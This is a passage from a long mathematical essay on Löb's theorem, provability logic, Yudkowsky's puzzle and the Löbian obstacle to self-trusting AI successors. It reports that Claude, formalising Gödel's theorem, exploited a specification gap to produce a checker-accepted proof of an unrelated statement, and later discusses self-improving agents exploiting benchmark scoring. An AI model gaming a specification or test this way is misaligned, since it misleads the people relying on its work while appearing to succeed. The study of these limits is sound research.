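Saitou and Noguchi verify all three conditions in the proof assistant Lean, for the standard provability formula of IΣ1 and of stronger theories, including PA. They prove D3 through the general fact about Σ1 sentences. They also prove Löb's theorem, its internal form and Solovay's theorem. They know of no earlier complete machine-checked proof of the incompleteness theorems that stays entirely within arithmetic.

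They see the main obstacle as the need to define formulas and proofs inside arithmetic and to prove basic facts about them there, rather than D3 in particular. Writing out these proofs in full would mean working with "a formal system inside a formal system inside a formal system". They avoid most of this by using Gödel's completeness theorem, which states that a theory proves every sentence that is true in all the structures that satisfy its axioms. They can therefore reason in ordinary mathematical language about an arbitrary structure that satisfies the axioms, and conclude that a formal proof exists. This is probably why D3 stands out less in their account than in that of Bailitis, who had to build the formal proofs.

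Coquand instead had Anthropic's language model Claude write the proof, which is about 50,000 lines in the proof assistant Agda, none of which he wrote himself. It proves Gödel's second theorem, not Löb's, for a system of arithmetic with symbols for many more functions than PA has. The numeral function caused difficulty here too. The proof needs the fact that a numeral contains no variables. This is obvious from outside the theory, but the theory has to prove it by induction. The lecture notes Coquand followed did not mention this, and he had to tell Claude to prove it.

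His project also shows the limits of machine checking. At one stage, the specification required the function that lists the theorems to include every theorem, but allowed it to list non-theorems too. Claude used this gap to give a very short proof of a statement that looked like Gödel's theorem but had nothing to do with provability. The proof assistant accepted the proof because each step was correct. Coquand concludes that someone must check independently that the formal statement means what it should. For Löb's theorem, this includes checking that □ really expresses provability, since even x = x satisfies D1, D2 and D3.

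## Why the theorem holds, and what it does not say

The thirteen lines prove Löb's theorem, but it is hard to see from them why the theorem is true. Another proof makes the reason clearer. It starts from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, according to which no consistent theory of the kind we are considering proves its own consistency.

### Gödel's theorem from Löb's

Gödel's theorem is the case of Löb's theorem in which P is "0 = 1". As we saw, T's consistency amounts to □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1, so if T proves that it is consistent, it also proves 0 = 1 and is inconsistent.

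To derive Löb's theorem from Gödel's instead, we need a proof of Gödel's theorem that doesn't already use Löb's. Heck (2012), in *The Derivability Conditions, Again*, gives one that matches Löb's proof through line 8, and credits Albert Visser with noticing the connection. Line 8 is □L → □P, which holds for any P. When P is "0 = 1", L is Gödel's sentence, which T proves equivalent to "L is not provable". Line 8 then means that if L is provable, T is inconsistent. So T proves that if T is consistent, then L is not provable, and so L holds. If T also proved its own consistency, it would prove L. By D1 it would then prove □L, and from L it would prove not-□L, so it would be inconsistent.

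A theory's proof of its own consistency would be no evidence that it is consistent, because an inconsistent theory proves every sentence, including the one that states its consistency. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* explains that the theorem matters because of what it implies about weaker theories. David Hilbert had hoped to prove the consistency of set theory in a modest theory of finite objects. But if set theory cannot prove its own consistency, no theory contained in it can prove set theory's consistency either.

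### Löb's theorem from Gödel's

*Incompleteness and provability logic* credits Saul Kripke with showing that Gödel's theorem implies Löb's. We want to show that if T does not prove P, then T does not prove □P → P.

1. Add the axiom not-P to T. The enlarged theory is consistent, because a contradiction in it would give a proof of P in T, by contradiction.
2. By Gödel's theorem, the enlarged theory does not prove its own consistency.
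3. The enlarged theory is consistent exactly when T does not prove P. The reasoning in step 1 shows this, and T can carry it out. So the enlarged theory does not prove not-□P, where □ still refers to T.
4. If T proved □P → P, the enlarged theory would prove not-□P, because it has not-P as an axiom. So T does not prove □P → P.

If T proves the reflection principle □P → P, then T with not-P added proves that P is unprovable in T. This is equivalent to the consistency of the enlarged theory, so the enlarged theory proves its own consistency. It can do that only if it is inconsistent, in which case T already proves P.

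### Proofs with nonstandard codes

If T does not prove P, then T with not-P added does not prove not-□P, so we can also add □P and still have a consistent theory. By Gödel's completeness theorem, every consistent theory has a model, a structure that satisfies its axioms. So in this case T has a model in which P is false and □P is true.

In this model, some number satisfies the formula "x codes a proof of P". It cannot be 0, 1, 2 or any other ordinary number, because T proves separately for each of these that it does not code a proof of P. The model must therefore contain extra numbers that are larger than every ordinary number. Logicians call both the model and its extra numbers nonstandard. The extra numbers behave like ordinary ones in most respects. For example, each is even or odd and has a next number, because PA proves this about all numbers.

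A nonstandard number that "codes a proof" of P satisfies the formula Proof in the model. Each line of the list it codes counts as an axiom or follows from earlier lines, and the last line is P. But the number of symbols in the list is larger than every ordinary number, so nobody could write the list out, even in principle. It is therefore not a proof, and its existence in the model gives no reason for P to be true there.

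T cannot rule out these false proofs. It would have to state that only ordinary numbers count as codes, but no formula singles out the ordinary numbers in a nonstandard model of PA. If one did, it would hold of 0, and of n + 1 whenever it held of n. By induction, it would then hold of every number in the model, including the nonstandard ones.

Every model of the theory we met earlier, PA with the false axiom "PA proves 0 = 1", must contain such a number, even though 0 = 1 is false in all of these models. The theory proves, for each ordinary number, that the number does not code a PA proof of 0 = 1, but it also proves that some number does.

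Goldbach's conjecture, G, is a less artificial example. If PA does not prove G, some model of PA makes □G true and G false. If G is true of the ordinary numbers, the even number in the model that is not a sum of two primes must be nonstandard, and so must the code of the "proof" of G. PA can carry out our earlier argument for □G → G, which turns a counterexample to G into a refutation of G, but this shows only that if G is provable, then either G is true or PA is inconsistent. In the model, PA is "inconsistent" because the model contains codes for both a proof and a refutation of G.

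### A diagram with two worlds

We can draw the same situation with GL, the modal logic based on D1, D2 and the internal form of Löb's theorem.

We evaluate formulas of GL using diagrams of "worlds" joined by arrows. The letter P is either true or false at each world, and □A is true at a world if A is true at every world its arrows lead to. If no arrow leaves a world, □A is true there for every A, even a contradiction. The arrows must not form loops, and if arrows lead from u to v and from v to w, an arrow must also lead from u to w.

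We need only two worlds:

```
World 1  ------>  World 2
P false           P false
```

| Formula | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| P | false | false |
| □P | false | true |
| □P → P | true | false |
| □(□P → P) | false | true |
| □(□P → P) → □P | true | true |
| (□P → P) → P | false | true |

We can read P as "0 = 1", World 1 as the ordinary numbers and World 2 as a nonstandard model. No arrow leaves World 2, so □P is true there although P is false. The reflection principle □P → P is true in World 1 but false in World 2, so it is not provable in World 1. To model a P that is true but unprovable, we only have to make P true in World 1, where the reflection principle is still true and still not provable.

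The internal form of Löb's theorem holds in both worlds, and it holds in every finite diagram of this kind. To see why, suppose □P is false at some world w. Then an arrow leads from w to a world where P is false. If we keep following arrows from there to worlds where P is false, we must reach a last one, because the diagram is finite and has no loops. Every arrow from that last world leads to a world where P is true, so □P is true there. But P is false there, so □P → P is false too. An arrow also leads from w to that world, so □(□P → P) is false at w. The argument fails if the diagram has loops. For example, if the only world has an arrow to itself and P is false there, then □(□P → P) is true but □P is false.

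Krister Segerberg proved in 1971 that GL proves exactly the formulas that are true at every world of every finite diagram of this kind. The encyclopedia article *Provability Logic* notes that he was unaware of the connection with arithmetic. Solovay's theorem of 1976 supplies that connection. If a formula is false at some world of such a diagram, we can replace its letters with arithmetical sentences so that PA does not prove the result.

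### No free proofs

If PA does not prove Goldbach's conjecture (G), a search for a PA proof of □G → G will fail too. At best, Löb's theorem offers a short cut because a proof of □G → G might be shorter or easier to find than a proof of G. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem* (2008), a drawn version of the proof with a puzzle attached, also uses Goldbach's conjecture as an example.

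A consistent theory of the relevant kind cannot prove reflection for any class of sentences that includes even one it does not prove. Yudkowsky considers only equations of the form x + y = z, but this class includes false equations such as "1 + 2 = 5", which a consistent theory of this kind does not prove.

The sentence "if PA proves that 6 is prime, then 6 is prime" is true, because PA does not prove that 6 is prime, and in PA's logic a conditional is true whenever its left side is false. Larry D'Anna, a reader of the cartoon guide, pointed out that set theory proves this sentence. PA does not, just as it does not prove the reflection principle for 0 = 1. Another reader thought that this was unsurprising, because PA never proves anything false and we cannot work out what would follow if it did. That reader misunderstood "if", since the false left side is enough to make the conditional true.

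### Yudkowsky's puzzle

The puzzle in *The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem* uses the deduction theorem, a standard result about logic. If T together with an extra axiom H proves F, then T alone proves H → F. The argument then runs as follows:

1. By Löb's theorem, whenever we have □P → P, we can prove P.
2. By the deduction theorem, (□P → P) → P.
3. In ordinary logic, (X → Y) → Y implies that if X is false, Y is true. So if P is not provable, P is true.
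4. We cannot prove that 2 = 1. Therefore 2 = 1.

Step 3 is correct. If X is false, X → Y is true, and then (X → Y) → Y gives Y. The mistake is in going from step 1 to step 2.

D'Anna's first answer was that the deduction theorem does not apply. That theorem requires a proof of P in the theory formed by adding □P → P to T as an axiom, whereas Löb's theorem assumes that T already proves □P → P. T can prove the internal form, □(□P → P) → □P, which has a □ in front of each side. In the diagram, this formula is true in both worlds, while (□P → P) → P is false in World 1.

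Each step of Löb's proof seems to work inside PA, so Yudkowsky asked why we can't add □P → P as an axiom, go through the same steps and end with P. He insisted that a full answer had to name the step that fails, which is step 8 in his ten-step version and corresponds to line 12 in ours.

We saw the same failure when the input to Löb's procedure used the extra axiom "PA is consistent". The enlarged theory proves L at line 11, but □L at line 12 requires a proof of L in T itself. Rice works through the steps for the enlarged theory in *Eliezer Yudkowsky's Löb's theorem puzzle* and finds the same gap. To fill it, we would need a rule that whenever the enlarged theory proves a sentence, it also proves that the sentence is provable in T. We have no reason to expect such a rule to hold, since the enlarged theory may prove more than T does.

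D'Anna considered both answers correct. The first is enough to reject the argument, but the second explains why it looked convincing. D1 is a rule about theorems of T, so we cannot apply it to something derived from a supposition.

Rice asks whether step 8 can be reached another way, and is unsure whether doing so would produce a contradiction. We can settle this by taking P to be "0 = 1". The formula (□P → P) → P is then equivalent in T to □(0 = 1), so a theory that proved it would prove its own inconsistency. A consistent theory can do that, but a sound one cannot, so no method will work if T is sound.

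A statement close to the puzzle's conclusion is true: if T proves that P is unprovable, then T proves P. This is because a theory that proves that some sentence is unprovable thereby proves its own consistency, and so is inconsistent and proves everything.

### The old theory and the enlarged theory

The puzzle depended on which theory □ refers to, and so does whether it is safe to add reflection as an axiom. □P abbreviates an arithmetical formula that describes the axioms and rules of one particular theory. If we add axioms to that theory, the formula still describes the original theory.

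Suppose that T is sound. We can add the reflection schema to it in two ways, which look identical if we write both as □P → P:

| New theory | Axioms added to T, one for each P | Result |
|---|---|---|
| U | if T proves P, then P | sound |
| V | if V proves P, then P | inconsistent |

U is sound because its new axioms are all true, since T proves only true sentences and adding axioms to make U does not change what T proves. Löb's theorem does not make U inconsistent, because U proves reflection for T but not for itself. If we read □ as provability in T, the proof fails at line 12, as in the puzzle. If we read it as provability in U, line 12 is fine, but U has no axiom that would give line 9. We can then add the reflection schema for U, and so on, but no consistent theory we reach this way proves its own reflection schema.

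V can be defined this way because the diagonal lemma lets us write axioms that refer to the theory they belong to. V satisfies D1, D2 and D3 and proves its own reflection schema, so by Löb's theorem it proves everything. Even adding just the single axiom "T together with this axiom is consistent" makes any T inconsistent, however reliable T was before, so the axiom is false.

The same thing happens in GL. If we add □A → A to GL as an axiom, the rule that lets us infer □A from A applies to the new axiom too, so □ now covers the enlarged system. The rule gives □(□A → A), the internal form of Löb's theorem then gives □A, and the new axiom gives A. This works for any A.

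Adding axioms that say T's proofs can be trusted was safe because T was sound. Consistency alone would not have been enough. As we saw, PA with the false axiom "PA proves 0 = 1" is consistent if PA is, but it proves that it itself proves 0 = 1. If we add the axiom "if the old theory proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", the new theory proves 0 = 1.

### Modest reasoners

In his puzzle book *Forever Undecided* (1987), the logician Raymond Smullyan retold Löb's theorem as a result about people who reason about their own beliefs, replacing "T proves P" with "the reasoner believes P". His reasoners believe every logical consequence of what they believe. When they believe something, they also believe that they believe it, and they believe that they reason in this way. These assumptions correspond to D1, D2 and D3.

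Smullyan gets the sentence L from an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. A reasoner goes there for a cure. His doctor, whom he trusts, has told him that if he believes the cure will work, it will. This is the reflection principle for "the cure will work". A native then says to him that if he ever believes the native is a knight, the cure will work. The native is a knight exactly when this statement is true, so the reasoner believes the equivalence that defines L. He can now reason as follows:

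1. Suppose I come to believe that he is a knight. Then I will believe what he said.
2. I will also believe that I believe he is a knight. So I will believe that the cure will work.
3. By what the doctor told me, the cure will then work.
4. So if I ever believe that he is a knight, the cure will work. This is what he said, so he is a knight.
5. Now I do believe that he is a knight, so the cure will work.

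The reasoner starts with only a conditional about the cure and ends up believing that the cure will work. If the doctor was right, the belief is also true.

Smullyan calls a reasoner conceited if, for every p, the reasoner believes "if I believe p, then p is true." A reasoner is modest if he believes this only for those p he already believes. Löb's theorem states that every reasoner of the kind described above is modest, provided that for every p he has a sentence like the native's. If such a reasoner is also conceited, he believes everything. Gödel's theorem also applies to modest reasoners, since a modest reasoner who believes in his own consistency is inconsistent.

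The word "modest" is slightly misleading. A modest reasoner lacks the general belief that his beliefs are true, but he need not suspect that any of them are false, and all of them may be true. He can also be confident in particular beliefs, because once he believes p, he believes that if he believes p, then p is true.

Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, applies the same reasoning to the standard logics of knowledge. These logics have an axiom that whatever an agent knows is true, and a rule that the agent knows every theorem, including that axiom. They also imply that an agent who knows something knows that they know it. If we add a sentence like L for every P, an agent knows everything, true or false. The standard logics avoid this because they do not provide such sentences. Ahrenbach argues that this omission makes them unsuitable for human-like agents, who can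 understand a sentence such as "if I know this sentence is true, then 1 + 1 = 2".

He adds that these logics often include self-reference anyway, because they define a fact as common knowledge if it is true and everyone knows that it is common knowledge. This example is weaker than he suggests, because the definition, unlike L, does not put the knowledge claim on the left side of a conditional, and the standard logics of common knowledge are consistent. His main argument still applies to any agent that accepts, for every P, a sentence equivalent to "if I know this sentence, then P".

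## What goes wrong when an agent must trust its successor

A modest reasoner can use its beliefs without believing in general that they are true, but it runs into trouble when it has to decide whether to hand its work to another reasoner that thinks as it does. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this decision in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California. In his announcement of the draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky credits substantial refinements to a 2012 workshop with Mihaly Barasz and Paul Christiano.

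Yudkowsky and Herreshoff were interested in programs that rewrite their own code. Such a program in effect builds a new agent to replace itself. Most rewrites should change little, so the new agent will usually have the same goal as the old one and decide in the same way. They call agents that approve such successors "tiling" agents, because the design repeats like the pattern on a tiled floor.

### An agent that acts only on proofs

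The agent in their model has a goal G and a theory T, and it follows one rule:

> Take an action only if T proves that the action achieves G.

The agent accepts any action for which it finds a proof, without looking for the best one. If it finds no proof, it does nothing.

One possible action is to build a successor with the same goal, theory and rule. The agent must first prove that this achieves G. Assuming the successor will do something, the natural argument is:

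1. The successor will act only if it has a proof in T that its action achieves G.
2. So whatever action it takes, it is provable in T that the action achieves G.
3. So the action achieves G.

The agent can establish step 1 by reading the successor's program, and step 2 restates it in terms of □. Step 3 goes from □P to P, where P is "this action achieves G", so the agent needs the reflection principle for P. It doesn't know which action the successor will choose, so it needs the principle for every action the successor might take. By Löb's theorem, T proves the principle for an action only if it already proves that the action achieves G. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this difficulty the Löbian obstacle.

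If T is sound, step 3 is correct, and anyone who trusts T can see that the successor is safe. The agent cannot use this argument, because it accepts only what T proves, and T does not prove its own soundness. It therefore rejects a successor exactly as reliable as itself.

The agent would not need step 3 if it worked out in advance what the successor would do and checked that action itself. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff exclude this with their Vingean principle, named after the writer Vernor Vinge. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) explains the principle as a requirement that any result of this kind allow for successors whose actions the agent cannot predict, so that trust has to come from more abstract reasoning about what the successor is like. The requirement is reasonable, since a main reason to build a better successor is that it may find actions the agent would have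 missed.

### Two registers

For example, the goal might be to fill two registers (places in a machine's memory that each hold a number) with numbers whose sum is 8 and whose product is 12. The agent can write 2 and 6 directly. T proves that 2 + 6 = 8 and 2 × 6 = 12, so the rule allows this.

Suppose the agent instead considers building a successor that will choose two numbers from 0 to 12, and will write them only if it has proved in T that they have the right sum and product. There are 169 pairs to choose from. Whichever pair (a, b) the successor writes, T proves that the pair is correct. To conclude that the pair really is correct, the agent needs this sentence for each of the 169 pairs:

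> □(a + b = 8 and a × b = 12) → (a + b = 8 and a × b = 12).

For (2, 6) and (6, 2), T proves the right side, so it also proves the whole sentence. For the other 167 pairs, the right side is false. If T proved the sentence for one of these, (0, 0), then by Löb's theorem it would prove that 0 + 0 = 8. So if T is consistent, it can't prove the sentence for (0, 0), and this argument can't rule out that the successor will find a "proof" that two zeros are correct and write them.

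The example is small enough that the agent could avoid the obstacle. It could run the successor's search itself and see that it ends with a correct pair, but the Vingean principle excludes this kind of prediction. It could also build a different successor that adds and multiplies the two numbers and writes them only if the results are 8 and 12. T can prove that such a calculation is correct, so the agent does not need reflection. The obstacle matters when the successor must rely on proofs because it cannot calculate whether an action achieves the goal, for example when the goal covers infinitely many cases.

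The obstacle also arises without a second machine. An agent that puts off its choice until tomorrow has to prove today that tomorrow's choice will achieve G, and tomorrow it will still act on proofs in T.

### Two looser rules for acting

A less strict rule for acting might seem to help, but two natural candidates fail.

One candidate refers to itself. The successor will take only actions that pass the rule, so perhaps the agent should count passing the rule as good enough. It would then take an action if T proves that the action either achieves G or passes this very rule. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence A, "this action passes", for which T proves

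> A ↔ □(the action achieves G, or A).

The agent can now approve its successor, but it also approves every other action. If T proves A, then T proves "the action achieves G, or A". T can carry out this reasoning about itself, so it proves □A → A, and by Löb's theorem it proves A, just as it proves Henkin's sentence. The argument uses no facts about the action, so the agent also approves writing two zeros.

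The other candidate is to let the agent act on a proof of □G as well as on a proof of G, where G now stands for the sentence "the goal is achieved". This weaker requirement fits what the agent has shown when its argument stops at step 2, which is only that the successor's action can be proved to succeed. The agent can then approve a successor that acts only on proofs of G, but this successor's rule is stricter than the agent's. If the successor also accepts proofs of □G, the agent can show only □□G, which the agent's rule does not accept.

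| The agent acts on proofs of | It can approve a successor that acts on proofs of |
|---|---|
| G | none, by this argument |
| G or □G | G |
| G, □G or □□G | G or □G |

Trusting a successor with the same rule always requires one more layer of "provably" than the agent accepts. Letting the successor accept any number of layers doesn't help, because the agent can then prove only that some number of layers is enough, while its own rule requires a proof with a particular number. The agent also can't remove a layer by inferring □G from □□G. That inference is the reflection principle for □G, so by Löb's theorem T proves it only if T already proves □G.

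### A rule that checks every step

A third way of loosening the rule does work, though for a different kind of goal. In *Working through a small tiling result* (2025), James Payor considers a program that is either offered chocolate or shown another program's source code and asked whether it accepts that program as its successor. It should accept the chocolate, and so should every program in any chain of accepted successors.

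A program is good if it accepts chocolate and accepts only good successors. Suppose program X accepts chocolate, and accepts a successor Y exactly when T proves that Y is good. To prove that X is good, T would have to prove that every Y it proves good is good. But some programs refuse chocolate, and T can prove that they are not good. For such a Y, the claim "if T proves that Y is good, then Y is good" amounts to the claim that T is consistent, which T cannot prove. So T cannot prove that X is good, and X does not accept a copy of itself.

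Payor then redefines a good program as one that accepts chocolate and accepts a successor only if T proves that the successor is good in this same sense. The diagonal lemma allows this definition because it refers to itself only inside □. X's rule now uses this definition too. To prove that X is good, T has to prove that if X accepts Y, then T proves that Y is good. This is X's rule, so T proves it immediately, and X accepts its copy.

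This definition refers to itself, as the failed rule did, but X does not accept everything. The failed rule joined the goal to the self-reference with "or", so a proof that an action passed was enough, even if the action did not achieve the goal. Payor joins them with "and", so a program that refuses chocolate fails the definition, whatever T proves about its successors.

However, "good" is now a weaker property. If X is good and accepts Y, then T proves that Y is good, but we need T to be sound to conclude that Y accepts chocolate. We can assume from outside that T is sound, but X cannot prove it. The method also works only if there is a requirement that every program in the chain must meet itself. The register example has no such requirement, because an agent that hands the task to a successor has not yet written anything, and its successors could keep handing it over forever.

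Payor calls the result brittle and points out that someone else had proposed the idea 13 years earlier. In his example, X still rejects a program that accepts Y when T proves that there is a proof that Y is good. To approve this program, T would have to remove one layer of "provable", a step the layered rule also needed.

### What a repair has to do

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff do not claim that the obstacle will block AI. According to their abstract, technical methods can avoid it, but these only partly resolve the underlying puzzles about rational coherence. Their model and the failures above suggest four conditions for a satisfactory repair:

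- The agent can approve a successor that shares its goal and closely resembles it.
- It can do so without predicting the successor's particular actions.
- The successor can do the same in turn, for any number of generations, without each one having to reason in a weaker theory than the last.
- The agent still rejects actions that do not achieve the goal.

Each condition is easy to meet if we give up another. The self-referential rule meets the first three conditions but not the fourth. An agent that builds successors with ever weaker theories fails the third, and one that checks every action in advance fails the second.

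### Whether the obstacle matters for real systems

One objection is that real AI systems do not decide what to do by proving theorems. Abram Demski, formerly of MIRI, explains in *Seeking Collaborators* (LessWrong, November 2024) that researchers began with formal logic because it had well-developed tools for self-reference, which probability theory lacked. This is a good reason to study the model, but it doesn't show that the obstacle affects a system whose beliefs do not behave like theorems. The objection therefore seems right about today's systems. It leaves open how such a system, or its designers, could justify trusting a successor whose actions they cannot predict.

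Perhaps tests could provide the justification. The history of the Gödel machine suggests that builders of self-improving systems think so. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed this machine in 2003 as a program that may rewrite any of its own code, including its proof searcher, once it has proved that the rewrite is beneficial. If the benefit depends on what the new proof searcher will approve, the machine seems to face the Löbian obstacle. But its successors do not use proofs. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) describes one of them, the Darwin Gödel Machine, which keeps an archive of self-modified coding agents and judges them by benchmark scores. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reviews such systems and finds that builders have generally replaced proof with statistical estimates or benchmark results.

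This avoids the obstacle, but it also gives up the guarantee that a proof would provide. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) lists several risks of a fixed test, including agents that learn to exploit flaws in the scoring. Even without such exploitation, a series of successful tests can hide a steady decline, as Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, show with a simple construction. Each version of a program attempts the same tasks, and the test counts only those it completes within a time limit. With six tasks, the versions perform as follows:

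| Version | Solved in time | Solved too late | Not solved | Test score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Every update raises the test score and lowers the true score. Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally running a test with a longer time limit, which would reveal the loss. So tests can justify some trust in a successor, but only for what they measure.

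Small risks also add up over many updates. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) compares two ways of screening updates. One uses a classifier that labels each update safe or dangerous and sometimes makes mistakes, while the other uses a verifier. To limit the total risk, the classifier's rate of wrong acceptances must fall quickly as the number of updates grows. Under the paper's assumptions, the classifier must then reject so many good updates that progress almost stops, whereas the number of useful updates that pass a verifier can grow in proportion to the number of steps. This is an argument for proof over testing, but a verifier that must approve a new verifier may run into the Löbian obstacle.

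Another suggestion, that the successor trust its predecessor instead of the reverse, also requires the reflection principle. The successor would reason that a careful predecessor must have proved in T that building it was safe. To get from "my predecessor proved that I am safe" to "I am safe", the successor needs the principle. It could do without the principle by checking each line of the proof, but the predecessor was unable to find such a proof in the first place. In any case, the predecessor has to decide before the successor exists.

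A reader commenting on Demski's post made the more modest suggestion of keeping part of the learning algorithm fixed, while the rest of the system could still become very powerful. If the fixed part does the checking, no agent has to approve a new checker, so this obstacle need not arise. The reply was that when we don't know what algorithm a trained system has learned, we can't rule out that it contains agents with their own views about self-improvement. This seems a fair objection to relying on the restriction in a system we don't understand, but not in one whose design we know.

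### Where interest stands

Few people still work on tiling. In *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski calls it perhaps the best-motivated approach to theoretical AI safety, but says he knew of nobody else who had worked on it and was continuing.

The reader who proposed the fixed part also asked how important the Löbian obstacle was. The answer, apparently from Demski himself, begins "I have lost interest in the Löbian approach to tiling". His main reasons are that results about probabilistic agents seem strong enough and that their solutions look less suspicious. He also thinks it is better to prove safety properties of a system as a whole than to require a proof of safety for every action. The theorems that Demski and colleagues published the following year, which they present as sketches, concern agents that maximise expected utility. The discussion under Payor's post includes the opposite view,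 that whatever works with probabilities should also work in logic once we find the missing pieces.

The same answer suggests that reasoning like Löb's may still be useful for cooperation, though Demski hopes to replace the theorem itself with a related result, Payor's lemma. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) gives the example of DupocBot, a program that reads its opponent's code and cooperates if it finds a sufficiently short proof that the opponent will cooperate. Suppose it plays against a copy of itself, and let P be "both cooperate". If there is a short enough proof of P, both programs find it and cooperate, so P is true. The theory can prove this implication, so a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length gives a proof of P, and both programs cooperate.

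The reflection principle is provable here because the programs act on the proof, which makes P true. A successor could write two zeros to the registers because of a proof that they are the right numbers, but the proof would not make their sum 8.

### Löb, Rice and Kleene in recent work

Recent papers on self-improving AI often cite Löb's theorem together with two results about programs. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem implies that we can write programs that obtain and use their own source code, much like the program that prints itself.

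Moser and colleagues consider an automatic gate that must accept an update if it is an improvement and reject it otherwise. In their example, the current program outputs 0, and an improvement is any program that outputs 1. They use Kleene's theorem to construct a program that runs the gate on its own code, then outputs 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it, so the gate is wrong either way. They acknowledge that this is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem for a single gate, and they mention the Löbian obstacle only as related work.

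Rice's theorem rules out a single procedure that gives the right answer for all programs. But an agent building a successor needs a proof about only one program, which it has designed itself, and we can prove a great deal about many particular programs. The Löbian obstacle instead concerns this one proof, and it would remain even if the agent had unlimited time to search.

A gate that accepts only proven improvements never accepts a bad update if its proof system is sound, but Moser and colleagues show that it must miss infinitely many good ones. In their example, the gate misses improvements because of what it cannot prove about the old program. If the new program outputs 1, we can prove this by running it, but there may be no proof that the old program never outputs 1, because the old program may run forever. This differs from the Löbian obstacle, which comes from having to trust the new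 program's reasoning.

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) applies Rice's theorem to self-modification. He proves that, for a broad class of modification rules, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its next modification will preserve a given safety property. He concludes that lasting certification is possible only for a system that has stopped changing what it computes.

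This conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose "safe" means giving an answer to every input, and the modification rule runs the old program on the input 0. If the answer is even, the new program answers every input with that number plus 2. If it is odd, the new program never answers. The rule meets the conditions of his theorem, because it turns the safe program that always answers 1 into an unsafe one. But if we start with the program that always answers 2, successive versions always answer 4, 6, 8 and so on. Each modification changes what the system computes, and a short induction proves that every version is safe.

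*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) makes a similar argument. It shows that an agent with limited resources has no general procedure for deciding whether it, or a modified successor, satisfies the paper's definition of general intelligence, and concludes that self-improvement strategies based on such internal certification are ill-posed. The result rules out strategies that need a general procedure, but an agent may still be able to prove what it needs about a particular successor.

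Löb's theorem plays a larger part in two other papers. *Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Godel-Tarski-Lob Limits* (2026) uses it to argue that a system cannot certify its whole reflection schema without moving to a substantially stronger theory. Zhang and colleagues treat Rice's theorem and the Löbian obstacle as separate problems for self-improvement. They respond to both by judging behaviour only over a limited period and requiring only approximate trust in a successor during that time. They also say that the Löbian obstacle prevents an agent from fully certifying a successor. This is too strong, because Löb's theorem leaves open whether an agent could approve a successor that reasons in a different theory from its own.

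## Trusting a different system from one's own

Löb's theorem limits what T can prove about T itself, but T can still prove the reflection principle for some other theories. For each finite set F of PA's axioms and each sentence P, for example, PA proves "if F proves P, then P".

The proof follows the obvious argument that F's axioms are true and its rules preserve truth. PA cannot express this argument for all sentences at once, because no formula of arithmetic defines arithmetical truth. But for any fixed limit on how often a sentence switches between "for every" and "there is", PA has a formula that defines truth for the sentences within that limit. A proof of P from F may contain sentences beyond the limit, but a theorem of Gerhard Gentzen's shows how to rewrite any proof so that its lines are about as simple as P and the axioms of F. PA can then show by induction that every line of the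 rewritten proof is true.

This is enough for the agent in the register example. Robinson arithmetic has only seven axioms, all of which PA proves, and it proves that 2 + 6 = 8 and 2 × 6 = 12. So an agent that reasons in PA can approve a successor that writes a pair only after proving in Robinson arithmetic that the pair is correct. But that successor can approve hardly any successors of its own, since Robinson arithmetic has no induction and proves few general facts about proofs. A successor that used a larger finite part of PA could approve more, because parts with more induction prove the consistency of parts with less. Each successor still has to use a weaker system than its predecessor, so the chain eventually ends.

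PA trusts each finite part of itself, but this trust does not extend to the whole theory. For each number n, PA proves that its first n axioms are consistent. It cannot prove the single sentence "for every n, the first n axioms are consistent", because every proof in PA uses only finitely many axioms, so that sentence amounts to the consistency of PA.

### A hierarchy of theories

We can also start from a stronger theory. Let T+1 be T together with the reflection schema for T, which is safe to add if T is sound. We use a slightly stronger form of the schema that also covers formulas with a variable, so it includes the axiom "for every number x, if T proves P(x), then P(x)" for each formula P. T+2 adds the schema for T+1, and so on. Each theory proves the reflection schema for every theory below it. It cannot prove the schema for any theory above it, because it would then prove that stronger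 theory consistent, and therefore prove its own consistency.

Alan Turing studied hierarchies of this kind in 1939 and extended them beyond the finite levels. T+ω has all the axioms of T+1, T+2, T+3 and so on, and T+ω+1 adds reflection for T+ω. The ordinals ω and ω+1 continue the counting after the ordinary numbers. Solomon Feferman proved in 1962 that if we describe the ordinals suitably in the language of the theory, such a hierarchy eventually proves every true sentence of arithmetic. No algorithm can pick out the suitable descriptions, which limits the usefulness of this result.

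An agent that reasons in T+1000 can approve a successor that reasons in T+999, which can approve one that reasons in T+998. The thousandth successor reasons in T and cannot approve another that reasons in T. The chain is still finite if it starts at T+ω. An agent there trusts T+n for every n, but it has to choose a particular n for its successor, and the chain then has at most n more steps within the hierarchy. An agent at T+ω+1 can approve a successor at T+ω, which then chooses n. Every strictly decreasing sequence of ordinals is finite, so the chain eventually ends no matter which ordinal it starts from.

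### What the successors lose

Goodstein sequences illustrate what an agent gives up when it moves to weaker proof systems. A Goodstein sequence starts with a number written as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents written in the same way. Each step replaces the base everywhere with the next larger number, then subtracts 1. For example, 4 is 2², which becomes 3³, or 27, and subtracting 1 leaves 26.

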